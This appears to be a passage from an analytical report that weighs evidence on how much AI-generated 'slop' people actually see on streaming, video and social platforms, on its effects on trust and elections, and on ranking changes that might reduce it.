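*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the accompanying survey, 74% of people who use streaming services thought they had none. The 57% figure includes anyone with even one such track, so it doesn't show how much AI music people listen to. If only one track in 500 were AI-generated, 57% of people with 420 randomly chosen tracks would have at least one. AI music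 could therefore be in most people's playlists while taking up very little of their listening.

### The first 500 videos

For video, the most widely quoted estimates come from Kapwing, a video-editing software company. Its researchers opened a new YouTube account in October 2025, watched the first 500 Shorts, and classed 104 (21%) as AI-generated, according to Kapwing's *AI Slop Report*. In May 2026 they did the same on TikTok and classed 294 of 500 videos (59%) as AI slop. *The TikTok AI Slop Report* describes how they sorted the videos by hand. Both percentages are shares of videos shown.

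*TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds* (Southern, 2026) makes clear that all 500 TikTok videos came from one account. A random sample of 500 videos from what all users see would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, but that figure doesn't apply here. A second new account, in another country or on another day, might have received a very different mix. The comparison between TikTok and YouTube is weaker still, because the tests were seven months apart and some of the difference may come from improvements in video generators over that time.

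A new account's feed also differs from a typical user's. TikTok starts new users on popular videos suited to a broad audience and to their location and language, then adjusts the feed to what they do. Someone who watches 100 short videos a day would see the first 500 in five days. Researchers who pause over a strange clip to decide whether AI made it may also influence the feed, because the platform may treat the pause as interest and show them more like it.

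In its other TikTok count, Kapwing checked 10,742 videos featured on the pages for popular tags in 20 categories. The results suggest that a person's interests affect how much generated content they see.

| Category | AI slop |
|---|---|
| Kids | 57.4% |
| Science and education | 35.0% |
| Health | 33.8% |
| History | 33.5% |
| Fitness | 1.6% |
| Music | 1.5% |
| Fashion | 1.3% |

If feeds resembled these tag pages, someone who watched only fashion and fitness would see about one AI video in every 70, while someone who watched only history and science would see about one in three. Small children would see the most, since people had made only three of the 100 videos the team checked under the tag #cartoonkids.

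Kapwing counted as slop any video with obvious AI visuals, along with low-quality compilations whose script and voice-over were clearly AI-generated. The count therefore includes careful work with visible AI images and misses realistic AI videos that fooled the researchers. The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* calls the method transparent but subjective, and notes that Kapwing has a commercial interest in video made by people. The copy-editors in Shaib and colleagues' study hardly agreed on which texts were slop, so another team might well have sorted the same videos differently.

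Kapwing also looked for AI slop among the top 100 trending YouTube channels in each country, 15,000 channels in total. It found 278 slop channels, which together had 63 billion views and an estimated income of $117 million a year, according to the Daily Dot. People start more than 200 billion Shorts a day, so all the views these channels had ever received equal less than eight hours of Shorts traffic. This suggests that the best-known slop channels take a tiny part of YouTube's audience, but it doesn't give the total share for AI videos, because many smaller channels also post them.

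Kapwing's estimate that the 278 channels earn $117 million a year is probably too high. It comes from Social Blade, a site that multiplies views by an average rate. For the most-viewed channel, India's Bandar Apna Dost, Social Blade estimated $4.25 million a year from 2.07 billion views, or about $2.05 per thousand. Creators told Digiday that Shorts paid them less than $0.20 per thousand. If most of the 63 billion views were of Shorts, the 278 channels would have earned less than $13 million. YouTube says it paid creators, artists and media companies more than $100 billion over four years, so even $117 million would be about half a percent of a year's payments.

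### LinkedIn, X and Reddit

Researchers can sort text automatically, so they can count far more of it. Pangram and GPTZero, two companies that sell AI detectors, offer browser extensions that check posts as people scroll, and both have published totals.

Spero (2026), in *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn*, analysed just over a million posts and replies that Pangram's users had scanned since April 2026. Pangram checks only items longer than 50 words, so the results exclude shorter ones. It classed 13.8% of the items as fully AI-generated, and more than 40% of LinkedIn posts over 250 words. The trade publication PYMNTS reported the LinkedIn figure under the headline *LinkedIn's Feed Is 41% Fake and the Cleanup Starts Now*. But the rate for all scanned LinkedIn items must have been about 26%, since LinkedIn supplied a third of the items scanned and 62% of those flagged.

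*Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reports a larger count from GPTZero, whose users have scanned 43 million different posts on nine sites since February. The 18% figure that most news stories repeated covers only five of those sites, from July to October.

| Site | GPTZero, share flagged as AI, July to October 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 42% |
| Facebook | 25% |
| X | 13% |
| Reddit and YouTube | About 5% each |

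Hutchinson (2026), in *More than 40% of LinkedIn posts flagged as AI-generated*, rounds the total up to about 20% of "overall social media". But people who install an AI detector are not typical users, and they don't read a typical mix of content. The average also depends heavily on which sites they visit. In Pangram's data, the sites other than LinkedIn had a combined rate of about 8%. If LinkedIn had accounted for a tenth of the scans instead of a third, the overall figure would have been about 10%, not 13.8%.

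Both companies count each post once, however many people saw it, but platforms can cut a post's exposure without removing it. In August 2026, LinkedIn's chief product officer said that members' views of what the company classes as AI slop had fallen 40% from a few weeks earlier, according to Fortune (2026). Suppose slop made up 40% of posts and received 40 of every 100 views before the change. It would then receive 24 of the remaining 84 views, or 29%, while still making up 40% of posts. GPTZero's figure for LinkedIn had risen from about 30% in March to 42% in July, as Deccan Chronicle's *AI Writes Almost Half of LinkedIn Posts Despite Slop Crackdown* (2026) reports, but a count of posts would not reveal a later fall in views.

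People may also see a post without spending any time on it. James Noll, a software engineer in Manchester who uses an AI detector on LinkedIn, told Bloomberg that he doesn't open the posts it flags.

On Reddit, by contrast, the overall rate probably understates how much AI text readers encounter. Pangram found AI content in only 4.4% of the Reddit items it scanned, mainly because replies made up 72% of them and people had written 98.1% of those replies. Among the posts that start a discussion, the rate was 11.6%, and more people usually see these posts than any one reply. Reddit has also worked to delete AI-generated posts, according to 404 Media, so scans probably miss some of what people upload.

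A third count differs widely from both. Entrepreneur reports that a review of 5,000 public LinkedIn posts in July found more than moderate use of AI in 81% of them, and in just under half of 5,500 Reddit posts. LinkedIn disputed the findings but gave no comparable figures. A post written by a person and tidied up by a chatbot might count as AI use in that review but not as fully generated text in Pangram's. That could explain part of the difference between 5% and nearly 50% on Reddit, though probably not all of it.

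The marketing agency Graphite reported in 2025 that AI writes about half of new English-language web articles but only about 14% of the articles that rank in Google's search results. As with Deezer, AI's share of what was published was much larger than its share of what people were likely to come across.

### What detector errors do to a count

A detector makes two kinds of mistakes. It flags some human writing and misses some AI writing. The share it reports is

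reported share = s × true share + f × (1 − true share)

where s is the fraction of AI texts it catches and f is the fraction of human texts it wrongly flags. The table shows the result for a detector that catches 90% of AI texts.

| Human texts wrongly flagged | Reported share if 2% are AI | Reported share if 40% are AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.8% | 36.0% |
| 1% | 2.8% | 36.6% |
| 5% | 6.7% | 39.0% |
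| 15% | 16.5% | 45.0% |

False positives inflate estimates of AI text most where it is rare, because there is more human text to flag wrongly. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of human writing would give an estimate more than three times the true share on a forum where 2% of posts are AI-generated, but it would come close to the true share on a site where 40% are.

Detectors can very often mistake human writing for AI output. Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems*, tested several detectors from academic research on Reddit and YouTube comments from 2019, when hardly anyone could have used AI to write them. The detectors flagged about 9% to 73% of the comments as AI-generated, depending on the detector and the forum. They did worse on shorter posts.

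Running the same detector on old and new posts helps, since only the increase can come from AI. But even then, Dutta and colleagues got conflicting results from two detectors on a Republican forum. RAIDAR flagged 11% of comments from 2019 and 22% from 2024, which on its own would suggest that AI comments had arrived in large numbers. With Binoculars, the share fell from 15% to 10%, which gives no sign of them.

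Dutta and colleagues didn't test Pangram or GPTZero, which did much better in an evaluation by the research group Epoch AI. Neither flagged any of 495 passages that well-known authors wrote before 2022, while a third commercial detector, Originality.ai, flagged 19. Pangram and GPTZero also caught nearly all the AI text generated from simple prompts. But when Epoch AI had models imitate a particular author, the two missed 10% and 11% of the passages, and about a quarter of those in a scientific style.

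This evidence suggests that the two companies' counts are more likely to miss AI text than to mislabel human text as AI. The main uncertainty is length. Epoch AI's passages were about 500 words long and written by skilled writers, while a typical post is much shorter and less polished. Length may also distort comparisons between posts. GPTZero flagged 38% of posts between 1,000 and 2,000 characters, about twice its average rate, which could mean that people use AI more for long posts or that long posts are easier to classify.

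Outsiders also can't easily check the companies' claims, because the detectors' stated accuracy rests on private data and methods, according to *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), an audit of commercial detectors. Both companies benefit when people worry about AI text, so they have little reason to discourage the most alarming reading of their counts, even if the counts are correct. GPTZero, for example, advertises its extension on a page with a countdown based on how fast AI content is growing on X, LinkedIn and Reddit.

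Academic estimates tend to be lower. *Machines in the Crowd* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) examined 51 large Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024. The study included only texts of at least 250 tokens (words or parts of words), which left about 9 million comments, and counted a comment as AI-generated only if a detector gave it a probability of at least 99%. By this standard, AI text was rare overall, though it reached up to 9% in some communities in some months. Teenagers' and science forums had some of the highest peaks, while r/politics never exceeded 1.3%. The true figures were probably higher because the threshold was so strict, and the study ends well before the two companies' counts begin.

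### Does each generated item draw more attention?

La Cava and colleagues also compared the AI comments' scores (upvotes minus downvotes) with those of 1,000 random samples of human comments from the same community and month. AI comments scored about as well as human ones, and in a few cases better.

This makes it hard to argue that readers on Reddit reliably ignored or punished AI text. But votes don't measure time spent reading, and the comparison doesn't show how many people saw each comment. An early reply under a popular post gets more votes than a late one, whoever wrote it. Readers may also not have known which comments AI wrote, so the result doesn't show how they would have voted if they had.

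Controlled evidence is scarcer. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (Shen, Bhatta and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment with 680 Americans in which AI tools increased engagement and the amount people posted, but lowered the perceived quality and authenticity of the content. If that holds more widely, a feed that ranks by engagement could favour posts made with AI even though users think less of them.

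High engagement with video can also be misleading because comments attacking a post count as engagement with it. Kapwing quotes a BBC journalist's observation that such comments on AI-generated posts often collect far more likes than the posts themselves. To find out whether people give AI clips more attention, researchers would need to compare watch time per showing for AI and human clips in the same position in the same feed. Platforms have that data, but Kapwing's counts of videos and channels don't include it.

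### Feeds with nothing but generated video

Two apps that offered only AI video were a test of whether people would choose to watch it. One was Sora, which OpenAI released at the end of September 2025. Users could make short clips from written instructions and watch other people's clips in a feed. People downloaded it more than a million times in under five days. OpenAI closed it in 2026.

Downloads show that people were curious about the app, not that they wanted to keep watching. AI music may also attract curiosity without lasting interest. In Deezer's 2026 survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 61% of streaming users said they would listen to a fully AI-generated track at least once out of curiosity, but 41% wanted to filter such tracks out.

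The comments on Sora suggest many users came to make videos as well as to watch them. Shen and colleagues read 254 comments under 41 videos. Some viewers praised the realism or said a clip had made them jump, but many asked for the prompt, complained that someone had stolen theirs, or wondered why they couldn't come up with such ideas. The sample is small and includes only videos with at least ten comments, so it overrepresents the most involved users. Still, an audience that mainly wants to try the tool may leave once the novelty wears off.

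Sora's closure shows that the app wasn't worth keeping for OpenAI's business, but it is only weak evidence that people don't want AI video. A company may close a popular app if it costs too much to run, and generating video takes far more computing power than storing clips that people have filmed.

Meta launched a similar feed, Vibes, in its Meta AI app in the same month as Sora. On the October 2025 investor call, Mark Zuckerberg said that people were coming back to it and that its use was growing quickly each week. He gave no figure for the time people spent on it, and a month-old product can grow quickly because it starts from almost nothing. Comparing demand for AI and human video would require knowing how much time the same people spent on Vibes and on Reels.

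Neither app settles what happens in a mixed feed, where a generated clip needs only to hold someone's attention until the next video.

### Who loses the attention?

The best evidence that generated content takes attention or income from human creators comes from music, though even that is mostly indirect. According to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026), artists worry about AI tracks because Spotify, Apple Music and several other services divide royalties by each artist's share of total streams. Extra streams therefore reduce everyone else's pay, as in Michael Smith's scheme, even if real listeners play as much human-made music as before.

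The loss depends on how many streams of AI tracks the service pays for. If a service paid for every stream and AI tracks had 3% of them, a musician who would otherwise earn $1,000 would get $970. On Deezer, which filters out the fraud it detects, the loss would be about $2 to $5. These figures are averages, and Chaimanowong's model predicts that people whose work resembles what a generator makes most often will lose the most. A composer of background piano music may therefore have lost much more than a singer with loyal fans. Deezer's published shares cover all genres together, so we can't use them to test this prediction.

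Larger numbers in this debate are usually forecasts or opinions. A study by CISAC, an international body for authors' societies, and the consultancy PMP Strategy estimated that nearly 25% of creators' revenues, or as much as €4 billion, would be at risk by 2028. Deezer took part in that study, and in its own survey 69% of respondents believed that fully AI-generated music threatened artists' livelihoods.

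Subtracting the AI tracks from Deezer's daily upload totals gives a rough check on whether AI has discouraged people from releasing music. The remaining tracks include songs that musicians made with some help from AI.

| Date | AI tracks per day | AI share of new tracks | Other tracks per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | About 91,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | About 97,000 |
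| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | About 94,000 |
| October 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | About 50% | About 90,000 |

The number of other tracks has hardly changed in 18 months, so almost all the AI music has added to human music rather than replaced it. But Deezer rounds its figures, the October share applies to peak days, and the last column includes any AI tracks that Deezer's detector missed. Musicians may also keep releasing songs while earning less from them, since most never earned much from streaming.

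Pictures allow a cleaner test of crowding out. Pixiv, a Japanese site where artists post illustrations, accepts AI-generated work but asks people to label it, so researchers don't have to rely on a detector. Shen and colleagues cite a study of how AI images have affected artists there and the feedback they receive. The study covered 15.2 million posts, of which 2.4 million, about 16%, were AI-generated. This figure, too, is a share of uploads rather than attention. Measuring crowding out would require tracking the views and comments of artists who were on the site before the generators arrived, and checking whether those whose subjects filled up with AI images lost more than the rest.

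For online video, the best-known reports come from creators. One is the French Whisperer's claim that AI slop caused the 60% fall in views of his history videos. There is a lot of AI video about history. But suppose AI videos made up 33.5% of history videos on YouTube, the share Kapwing reported for TikTok. If total viewing stayed the same and AI videos drew as much viewing on average as human ones, human channels would lose about a third of their views on average. AI slop alone could explain a 60% fall only if it drew much more attention per video than human work, or if it hit his kind of video especially hard. The second is possible, because he makes calm videos that people listen to in bed, and Adavia Davis makes six-hour AI documentaries for the same use.

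A better test would compare channels across Kapwing's categories. If AI videos take viewers from human creators, established history and science channels should have lost more viewers since 2024 than channels of the same size in fashion and fitness, where AI videos are still rare. YouTube could easily make this comparison, but a single creator can't.

LinkedIn's crackdown created a similar opportunity to test whether slop takes attention from human posts. If human posts gained views when views of slop fell by 40%, slop had been taking attention from them. If people instead spent less time on the site, much of the attention slop received would not have gone to anyone else. LinkedIn has announced the drop, but not what happened to views of human posts or time spent on the site.

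## What does it do to knowledge and trust?

Generated content can do harm without taking up much attention, as when a scam fools one person. It can also fill a feed and leave everyone who scrolls past it no worse informed. Weedon and colleagues therefore separate first-order harms, which people can trace to a particular item, from second-order harms, which build up across many items that may each be harmless. A voter who believes a forged video has suffered a first-order harm. Second-order harms include readers spending longer checking what they see, starting to doubt accurate reports, or repeatedly meeting the same few ideas.

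To prove direct harm, researchers have to show that people saw an item, believed it, and then thought or acted differently from similar people who hadn't seen it. A view count measures only the first of these. Scams are even harder to trace because the slop often serves only to attract an audience. Weedon and colleagues describe pages that gain followers with AI images and then send them to phishing sites or fraudulent offers, so a study of the posts alone would miss the theft.

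To measure harm that builds up, researchers need to compare people who have seen a lot of generated material with people who have seen little, and test how both groups judge other material, especially true reports. General doubt can do harm because most of what people read is accurate. Suppose someone reads 95 true stories and five false ones, and believes 80% of the true and 40% of the false. If exposure to fakes lowers both rates by ten percentage points, this person will reject 9.5 more true stories and only 0.5 more false ones.

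### Generated fakes on X

X lets users write notes correcting misleading posts, and it publishes the data. For *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) collected about 152,000 pairs, each consisting of a note and a post with misleading pictures or videos, from January 2021 to January 2026. They used keywords and an AI model to sort the media into AI-generated, edited, and "miscaptioned", meaning real pictures or footage with a false description. In a manual check of 600 pairs, 87% to 95% of the labels were right, depending on the category.

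| | AI images | Miscaptioned images | AI videos | Miscaptioned videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the images or videos | 16.3% | 60.2% | 12.8% | 75.6% |
| Chance of going viral | 1.56% | 0.91% | 1.25% | 0.97% |
| Median time to first note | 11.7 hours | 9.4 hours | 11.3 hours | 9.1 hours |
| Chance that raters agree on a note | 30.5% | 28.4% | 36.2% | 29.5% |

A post on X counted as viral if its combined likes, reposts and replies put it in the top 1% for that month. AI images were about 1.7 times as likely to go viral as real images with misleading captions, and AI videos were about 1.3 times as likely as miscaptioned real videos. But miscaptioned posts were so much more common that they still made up roughly 55% of the misleading images that went viral and 73% of the videos.

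Chrysidis and his co-authors also compared the kinds of reaction, using an index:

E = z(reposts) + z(replies) − 2 × z(likes)

Each z is the number of standard deviations by which a post beat that month's average, on a logarithmic scale. A post with average reposts and replies but likes one standard deviation above average scores −2. AI-generated posts scored lower than miscaptioned ones, so their likes ran further ahead of their replies and reposts. (A low score doesn't mean that a post drew few replies.)

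Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that miscaptioned posts provoke argument while AI-generated ones win quiet approval, but they didn't test why. A post's subject may matter more than the technique. A real photograph under a false caption usually concerns a news event that people already disagree about, while a generated picture can show whatever its maker thinks people will like. Comparing AI-generated and miscaptioned posts about the same event would help separate the effects of subject and technique. Whatever the reason, the lower weight X has given replies since 2023 should favour posts that mostly draw likes, as it did the animal picture in the worked example.

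The data cover only posts that someone flagged and that were still online when the researchers collected them. They exclude accurate posts and any fake that fooled every note-writer, so the study can't show whether AI fakes spread faster than the truth. Likes also don't show belief, because some people who liked a generated picture may have known it was generated.

### Elections from 2024 to 2026

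Weedon and colleagues write that research on the 2024 elections suggested people had mostly not used generative AI to spread misinformation on a large scale. That agrees with Simon and Altay's conclusion that the predicted effects never came. But the finding describes how people used the tools in 2024, and by 2026 American campaigns were using them far more.

The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million in the run-up to the midterms, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle (Xinhua, *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?*, 2026). The project thought this was almost certainly too low, because AI is hard to spot. One ad showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at a card that read "Death to America". An earlier count, described in Franz and Ridout's *We’ve tracked $80M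 of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026), included many ads that didn't disclose their use of AI. Only some states require this disclosure.

The finite-attention argument is less reassuring for political ads than for ordinary posts, because a campaign can pay to put a fake in front of voters. Even so, Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported after the vote that the ads had not changed people's minds. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won his Senate race in Texas. This fits Javaid's conclusion but doesn't prove it, because he might have won by more without the deepfakes. Republican strategists said that campaigns were still learning how to use AI, so later ads may work better.

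Voters can also get false information when they ask AI about an election. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes an audit in which chatbots and Google's AI summaries correctly answered most questions about when, where and how to vote 92% to 95% of the time. They did worse in Spanish than in English or Chinese. Only 8% of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. If each of them had asked one such question, about one adult in 200 would have received a wrong answer. AI search summaries reach more people. In a political consultants' survey cited by Xinhua, about two in five voters had received election details from one. Neither survey shows how many people missed a deadline or went to the wrong polling place because of a wrong answer.

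Some of the best-documented deception targeted editors. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 false stories for small and medium-sized outlets around the world, some of which published them. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) cites this as a case of a company catching an abuse. The case is firm evidence that AI text fooled professionals, but it doesn't show what readers made of the stories.

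### A more cheerful web

In April 2026 Wired reported that AI was making the web falsely cheerful. The study behind the report, *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026), sampled English text from the Internet Archive's copies of websites published between August 2022 and May 2025. Pangram's detector flagged AI-generated or AI-assisted sites, and a second program, trained on tweets, scored how positive the text was. The flagged sites averaged 0.70, compared with 0.34 for the rest, a difference of 107%. Months with more AI text also had more positive text overall (correlation 0.56).

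By mid-2025 about 35% of new sites contained such text. If the other sites kept their average of 0.34, that share would raise the average for all new sites to about 0.47. This is a noticeable change, but the program measured positive wording and could not detect whether the cheerfulness was false. Companies may use AI more for product pages and advertisements, which were already cheerful when people wrote them. AI use and positive wording could also have risen over those years for separate reasons.

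*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) avoids some of these problems because it compares texts of one kind. It found that petitions became modestly more positive after a petition site added an AI writing tool. But a survey of earlier research, *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), reports that AI text is consistently more neutral than human text, and that studies disagree about whether it is more positive. So the effect probably depends on the model and on what people ask it to write.

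Dolezal and colleagues also found that AI sites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other sites were. Both similarity scores were very low (0.070 for AI sites and 0.053 for the others, where 1 would mean identical), as one would expect of pages on unrelated subjects. The researchers found no significant loss of variety in writing style, though 83% of the Americans they surveyed believed that individual styles were disappearing. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) compared articles about the same event on the same day, and found that AI rewriting can instead make coverage more varied while leaving out where the information came from, which would make each version harder for readers to check.

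The same web study found no significant increase in false statements, which most of the Americans surveyed had also expected. But its test was small. Fifty people each checked up to five claims from each of five articles, or at most 38 claims per month of the study. If one claim in ten were false, a monthly estimate would typically be off by about five percentage points. The study is good evidence against a collapse in accuracy, but it could easily have missed a modest decline.

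Some errors would also be hard to catch by checking claims one at a time. Weedon and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT presented outdated research on Neanderthals as current. They worry about AI history channels on YouTube for the same reason. One video about how medieval peasants survived cold nights had 2.3 million views when a reporter noticed its narrator break down mid-sentence. A student who wants a reliable history of Pompeii may need longer to find one, even if no video contains a glaring mistake.

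### Do readers start to doubt what is true?

*AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports that experts told Axios before the midterms that voters might begin to doubt real images as well as fall for fakes. Election officials share this fear, according to Bode and Groome. Researchers could test it by showing generated fakes to only some people, then asking everyone to judge the same true reports. The available experiments mostly test the narrower question of how people judge a text that they know or suspect an AI helped to write.

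In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) had two AI models each rewrite six real posts from before 2020 in four ways. Each of 214 participants rated the trustworthiness and transparency of one original and three rewritten posts, all without labels. Rewriting had no detectable effect on either rating. When the researchers then asked which posts AI had altered, participants were right 49% of the time, about the same as guessing. When unsure, they tended to assume that a person had written the post.

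On this evidence, ordinary AI editing does little to damage trust, at least while readers aren't thinking about it. A more worrying result came from the instruction that raised ratings the most, which included adding an idea that wasn't in the original. Readers found these posts more trustworthy, although nobody had checked the new material and the supposed author had never said it.

Joos and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Jakesch and others in which participants trusted Airbnb hosts less when they believed an AI had helped write the profiles, even though people had written them. In six later experiments with more than 4,600 people, participants couldn't reliably tell AI-written profiles from human ones, so such distrust will often fall on people who wrote their own. But a 2024 experiment by Li and Yang found that telling readers a text was AI-generated made no significant difference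 to its credibility. The size of the effect is therefore unsettled even for a single text, and showing a lasting loss of trust in everything would take further evidence.

Automatic detection tools could make misplaced doubt worse. Chrysidis and colleagues tested six systems on about 21,700 images from X, half of them AI-generated and half real. The most accurate, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, caught 55% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 15% of the real ones. At those rates, if one picture in ten were AI-generated, 71% of the pictures it flagged would be real. All six systems caught fewer AI images from late 2025 than from early 2023, because the generators had improved. Newer systems may do better, but Ahmed writes that when the Brennan Center, a policy institute, tested chatbots in 2026, most couldn't identify AI-generated media even when they had made it themselves.

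People who complain about slop rely on simpler clues. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* sorted Reddit users' comments about slop into four themes: defects in the content, promotion by algorithms, resistance by users, and entertainment. Users pointed to merged bodies, a sign that read "expror" instead of "exit", and characters who die and then return. They also objected to cruelty, such as videos of kittens in a blender, and to invented celebrity deaths. Based on these comments, the study proposes defining slop as inherently defective AI content that platforms help spread and audiences argue over.

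Comments that use the phrase "AI slop" can't show how most people judge what they see, but these comments suggest a problem with spotting fakes by their flaws. Someone who has learned to look for extra fingers may trust a picture that has none, and image generators make fewer such mistakes every year.

### Slop as cover for deception

Officials excused an altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong as a meme. Renée DiResta's point about the photograph is part of a wider argument that harmless slop gives cover to people who want to deceive. In Weedon and colleagues' account of that argument, a mass of generated material makes synthetic pictures seem normal, increases the resources needed for checking, and supports pages and networks that can later spread something worse. DiResta sorts AI content by whether it concerns a real person or event and whether it leads the viewer to act.

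| | Only seeks attention | Leads to an action |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | Filler such as Shrimp Jesus | Spam that leads to phishing or unwanted software |
| About someone or something real | Insinuation that its maker can call "just a meme" | Impersonation, extortion or false instructions |

On her account, the filler in the top left gives cover to the material in the bottom row. "Cover" could mean that slop keeps people from noticing a targeted fake, or that it gives the fake's maker an excuse to laugh it off when they do.

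The notes on X give the camouflage idea slight support. The first note took about two hours longer to appear on AI-generated images and videos than on miscaptioned ones. But raters were somewhat more likely to agree on the notes for AI-generated posts, especially videos. Posts that provoke less argument may also attract fewer critics, which would explain the delay without any camouflage. Since X publishes its notes, researchers could test the idea better by checking whether the delay grew as AI posts multiplied.

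Other cases suggest that deceivers often don't need slop to hide in. The Iranian operatives placed their stories among ordinary journalism, and most of the misleading pictures on X were real ones with false captions. DiResta accepts that real photographs can deceive this way, but that weakens the claim that slop makes the deception possible.

The evidence that slop serves as an excuse is that one photograph. DiResta infers that earlier AI cartoons made the public readier to accept the officials' defence, but politicians excused insults as jokes long before image generators existed. An experiment could test this inference by showing some people a week of AI political cartoons, then showing everyone the same altered photograph and excuse.

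DiResta's argument that slop makes people less watchful is also in tension with the fear that it makes them doubt everything. Less watchful people should believe more fakes, while suspicious people should believe fewer fakes but also fewer genuine pictures. That suspicion would help a politician caught out by a real recording, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. Slop could affect different people in these opposite ways, and a study that reported only average belief might then find no change.

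### What the platforms don't share

X's notes are public, which is partly why so much of the evidence on visual fakes comes from X. Facebook became harder to study in August 2024, when Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers had used to follow public posts there. Weedon and colleagues say outsiders often lack the data to measure how common poor content is, or to separate its effects from those of the ranking system.

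The biggest gap in the evidence is data on exposure. Platforms record which items each person saw and for how long, but outside researchers generally don't have those records. Without them, the claims that slop wears down trust over months or years and that it dulls people's attention to targeted fakes rest on short experiments and on what people say worries them. Researchers can follow a link from a Facebook page to a scam site, but they can't count how many followers clicked it and lost money.

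Meta or TikTok could narrow the gap by sharing the viewing records of users who agree to this and to answering surveys. Researchers could then test whether people whose feeds filled up with generated clips became worse at telling true reports from false ones. They would still have to account for people partly choosing their own feeds, ideally by having the platform show fewer generated clips to a random half of the volunteers.

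## Would a different score, different pay or labels help?

A platform that wants less slop can change how it ranks posts, what it pays for, or what it tells users about a post's origin. Much of the research has been on ranking, though largely in simulations and small experiments. Platforms have mostly changed their rules on pay and labels.

### Making likes depend on replies

X's ranking formula adds up predicted reactions, so enough likes can make up for a lack of replies. Li and Gao argue that this helps unreliable sources, because their posts draw relatively more one-tap reactions. They took 40 million posts about the 2024 US election and labelled 2.2% of them by the reputation of the news sites they linked to. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of all replies, reposts and quotes when the post linked to a low-credibility site, and 46% when it linked to a high-credibility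 one.

Their remedy multiplies the usual sum by a "gate", a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how many replies and quotes the system expects:

score = S × σ((R − θ) ÷ s)

S is the usual sum, R is the part of it that comes from replies and quotes, and θ is the threshold. σ is an S-shaped curve that equals 0.5 when R equals θ, and approaches 0 as R falls below θ and 1 as R rises above it. The parameter s sets how steep the curve is. The table uses invented scores, with θ = 1 and s = 0.2.

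| | Replies and quotes (R) | Likes and reposts | Usual sum (S) | Gate | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post C | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.88 | 1.50 |
| Post D | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

Post D has the higher sum but falls far behind C once the gate applies. Each platform would have to choose a threshold that suits its own predictions. In the earlier example of a text post and a generated animal picture, R was below 0.3 for both, so a threshold of 1 would have held back both.

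To test the gate, Li and Gao adjusted their rebuilt version of X's 2023 system until the simulated posts drew about as many replies as real ones, then ran 2,500 posts from each kind of source through several scoring rules. The gate lowered the exposure of low-credibility posts relative to high-credibility ones more than any other rule did. Li and Gao call this narrowing the credibility gap, which is confusing because low-credibility posts were already behind and the gate put them further behind. On X itself, original posts linking to low-credibility sites got about a third as many impressions as those linking to high-credibility sites.

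Changing the weights did much less than the gate. Of 2,083 combinations of weights, 74.3% widened the gap, shifting exposure towards low-credibility sources, and only 1% achieved even half of the gate's effect. The best achieved about three-quarters of it, but only by counting nothing except quotes, which would produce a very different feed. Among combinations that kept the order of posts close to X's own, the best achieved 24% of the gate's effect. The weights that X published in August 2026 made no significant difference.

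One result fits poorly with Li and Gao's explanation that likes make up for missing replies. If that were the problem, giving likes and reposts no weight should solve much of it, but this achieved only 6.9% of the gate's effect. The gate probably works mainly because it cuts a post's whole score when few replies are likely, which is a much harsher penalty than ignoring its likes.

The gate's effect on exposure was also modest. Li and Gao report that low-credibility posts lost 5% of their share of exposure at a threshold of 1 and 8% at a threshold of 2. Their figures imply that this share fell from about 44% to 42% and 41%, respectively.

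In the simulation, the gate raised predicted engagement per exposure by 17% at a threshold of 1, and the top 10% of posts were the same with or without it. But X delivers only 35 posts from a pool of a few thousand, or roughly the top 1% or 2%. If the gate mostly reorders the middle of the ranking, many people might see almost no change in their feeds. The simulation could not test this, because it gave every post exposure in proportion to its score.

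For their main result, Li and Gao judged credibility by the site a post linked to, not by whether the post itself was true. When they had a language model rate the claims in 400 posts, the gate moved the misleading ones down slightly less than the others. They found the same pattern in 851 posts, nearly all misleading, to which X users had attached notes. Adding a text classifier with a small weight pushed misleading posts down and kept most of the gate's original effect, but they trained the classifier on only those 400 posts and present it as a proof of concept.

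The gate would hold back pictures that collect likes but little discussion, including many AI-generated fakes, which Chrysidis and colleagues found drew more likes relative to replies than miscaptioned photographs did. It would also hold back pictures made by people that draw the same response, such as a photograph of a sunset. And it would make replies more important, although Epstein and colleagues found that replies match people's values less well than likes do. Li and Gao expect replies to be harder to fake than likes because they take effort to write, but language models have removed much of that effort, and X has already had to create a label for AI-written replies.

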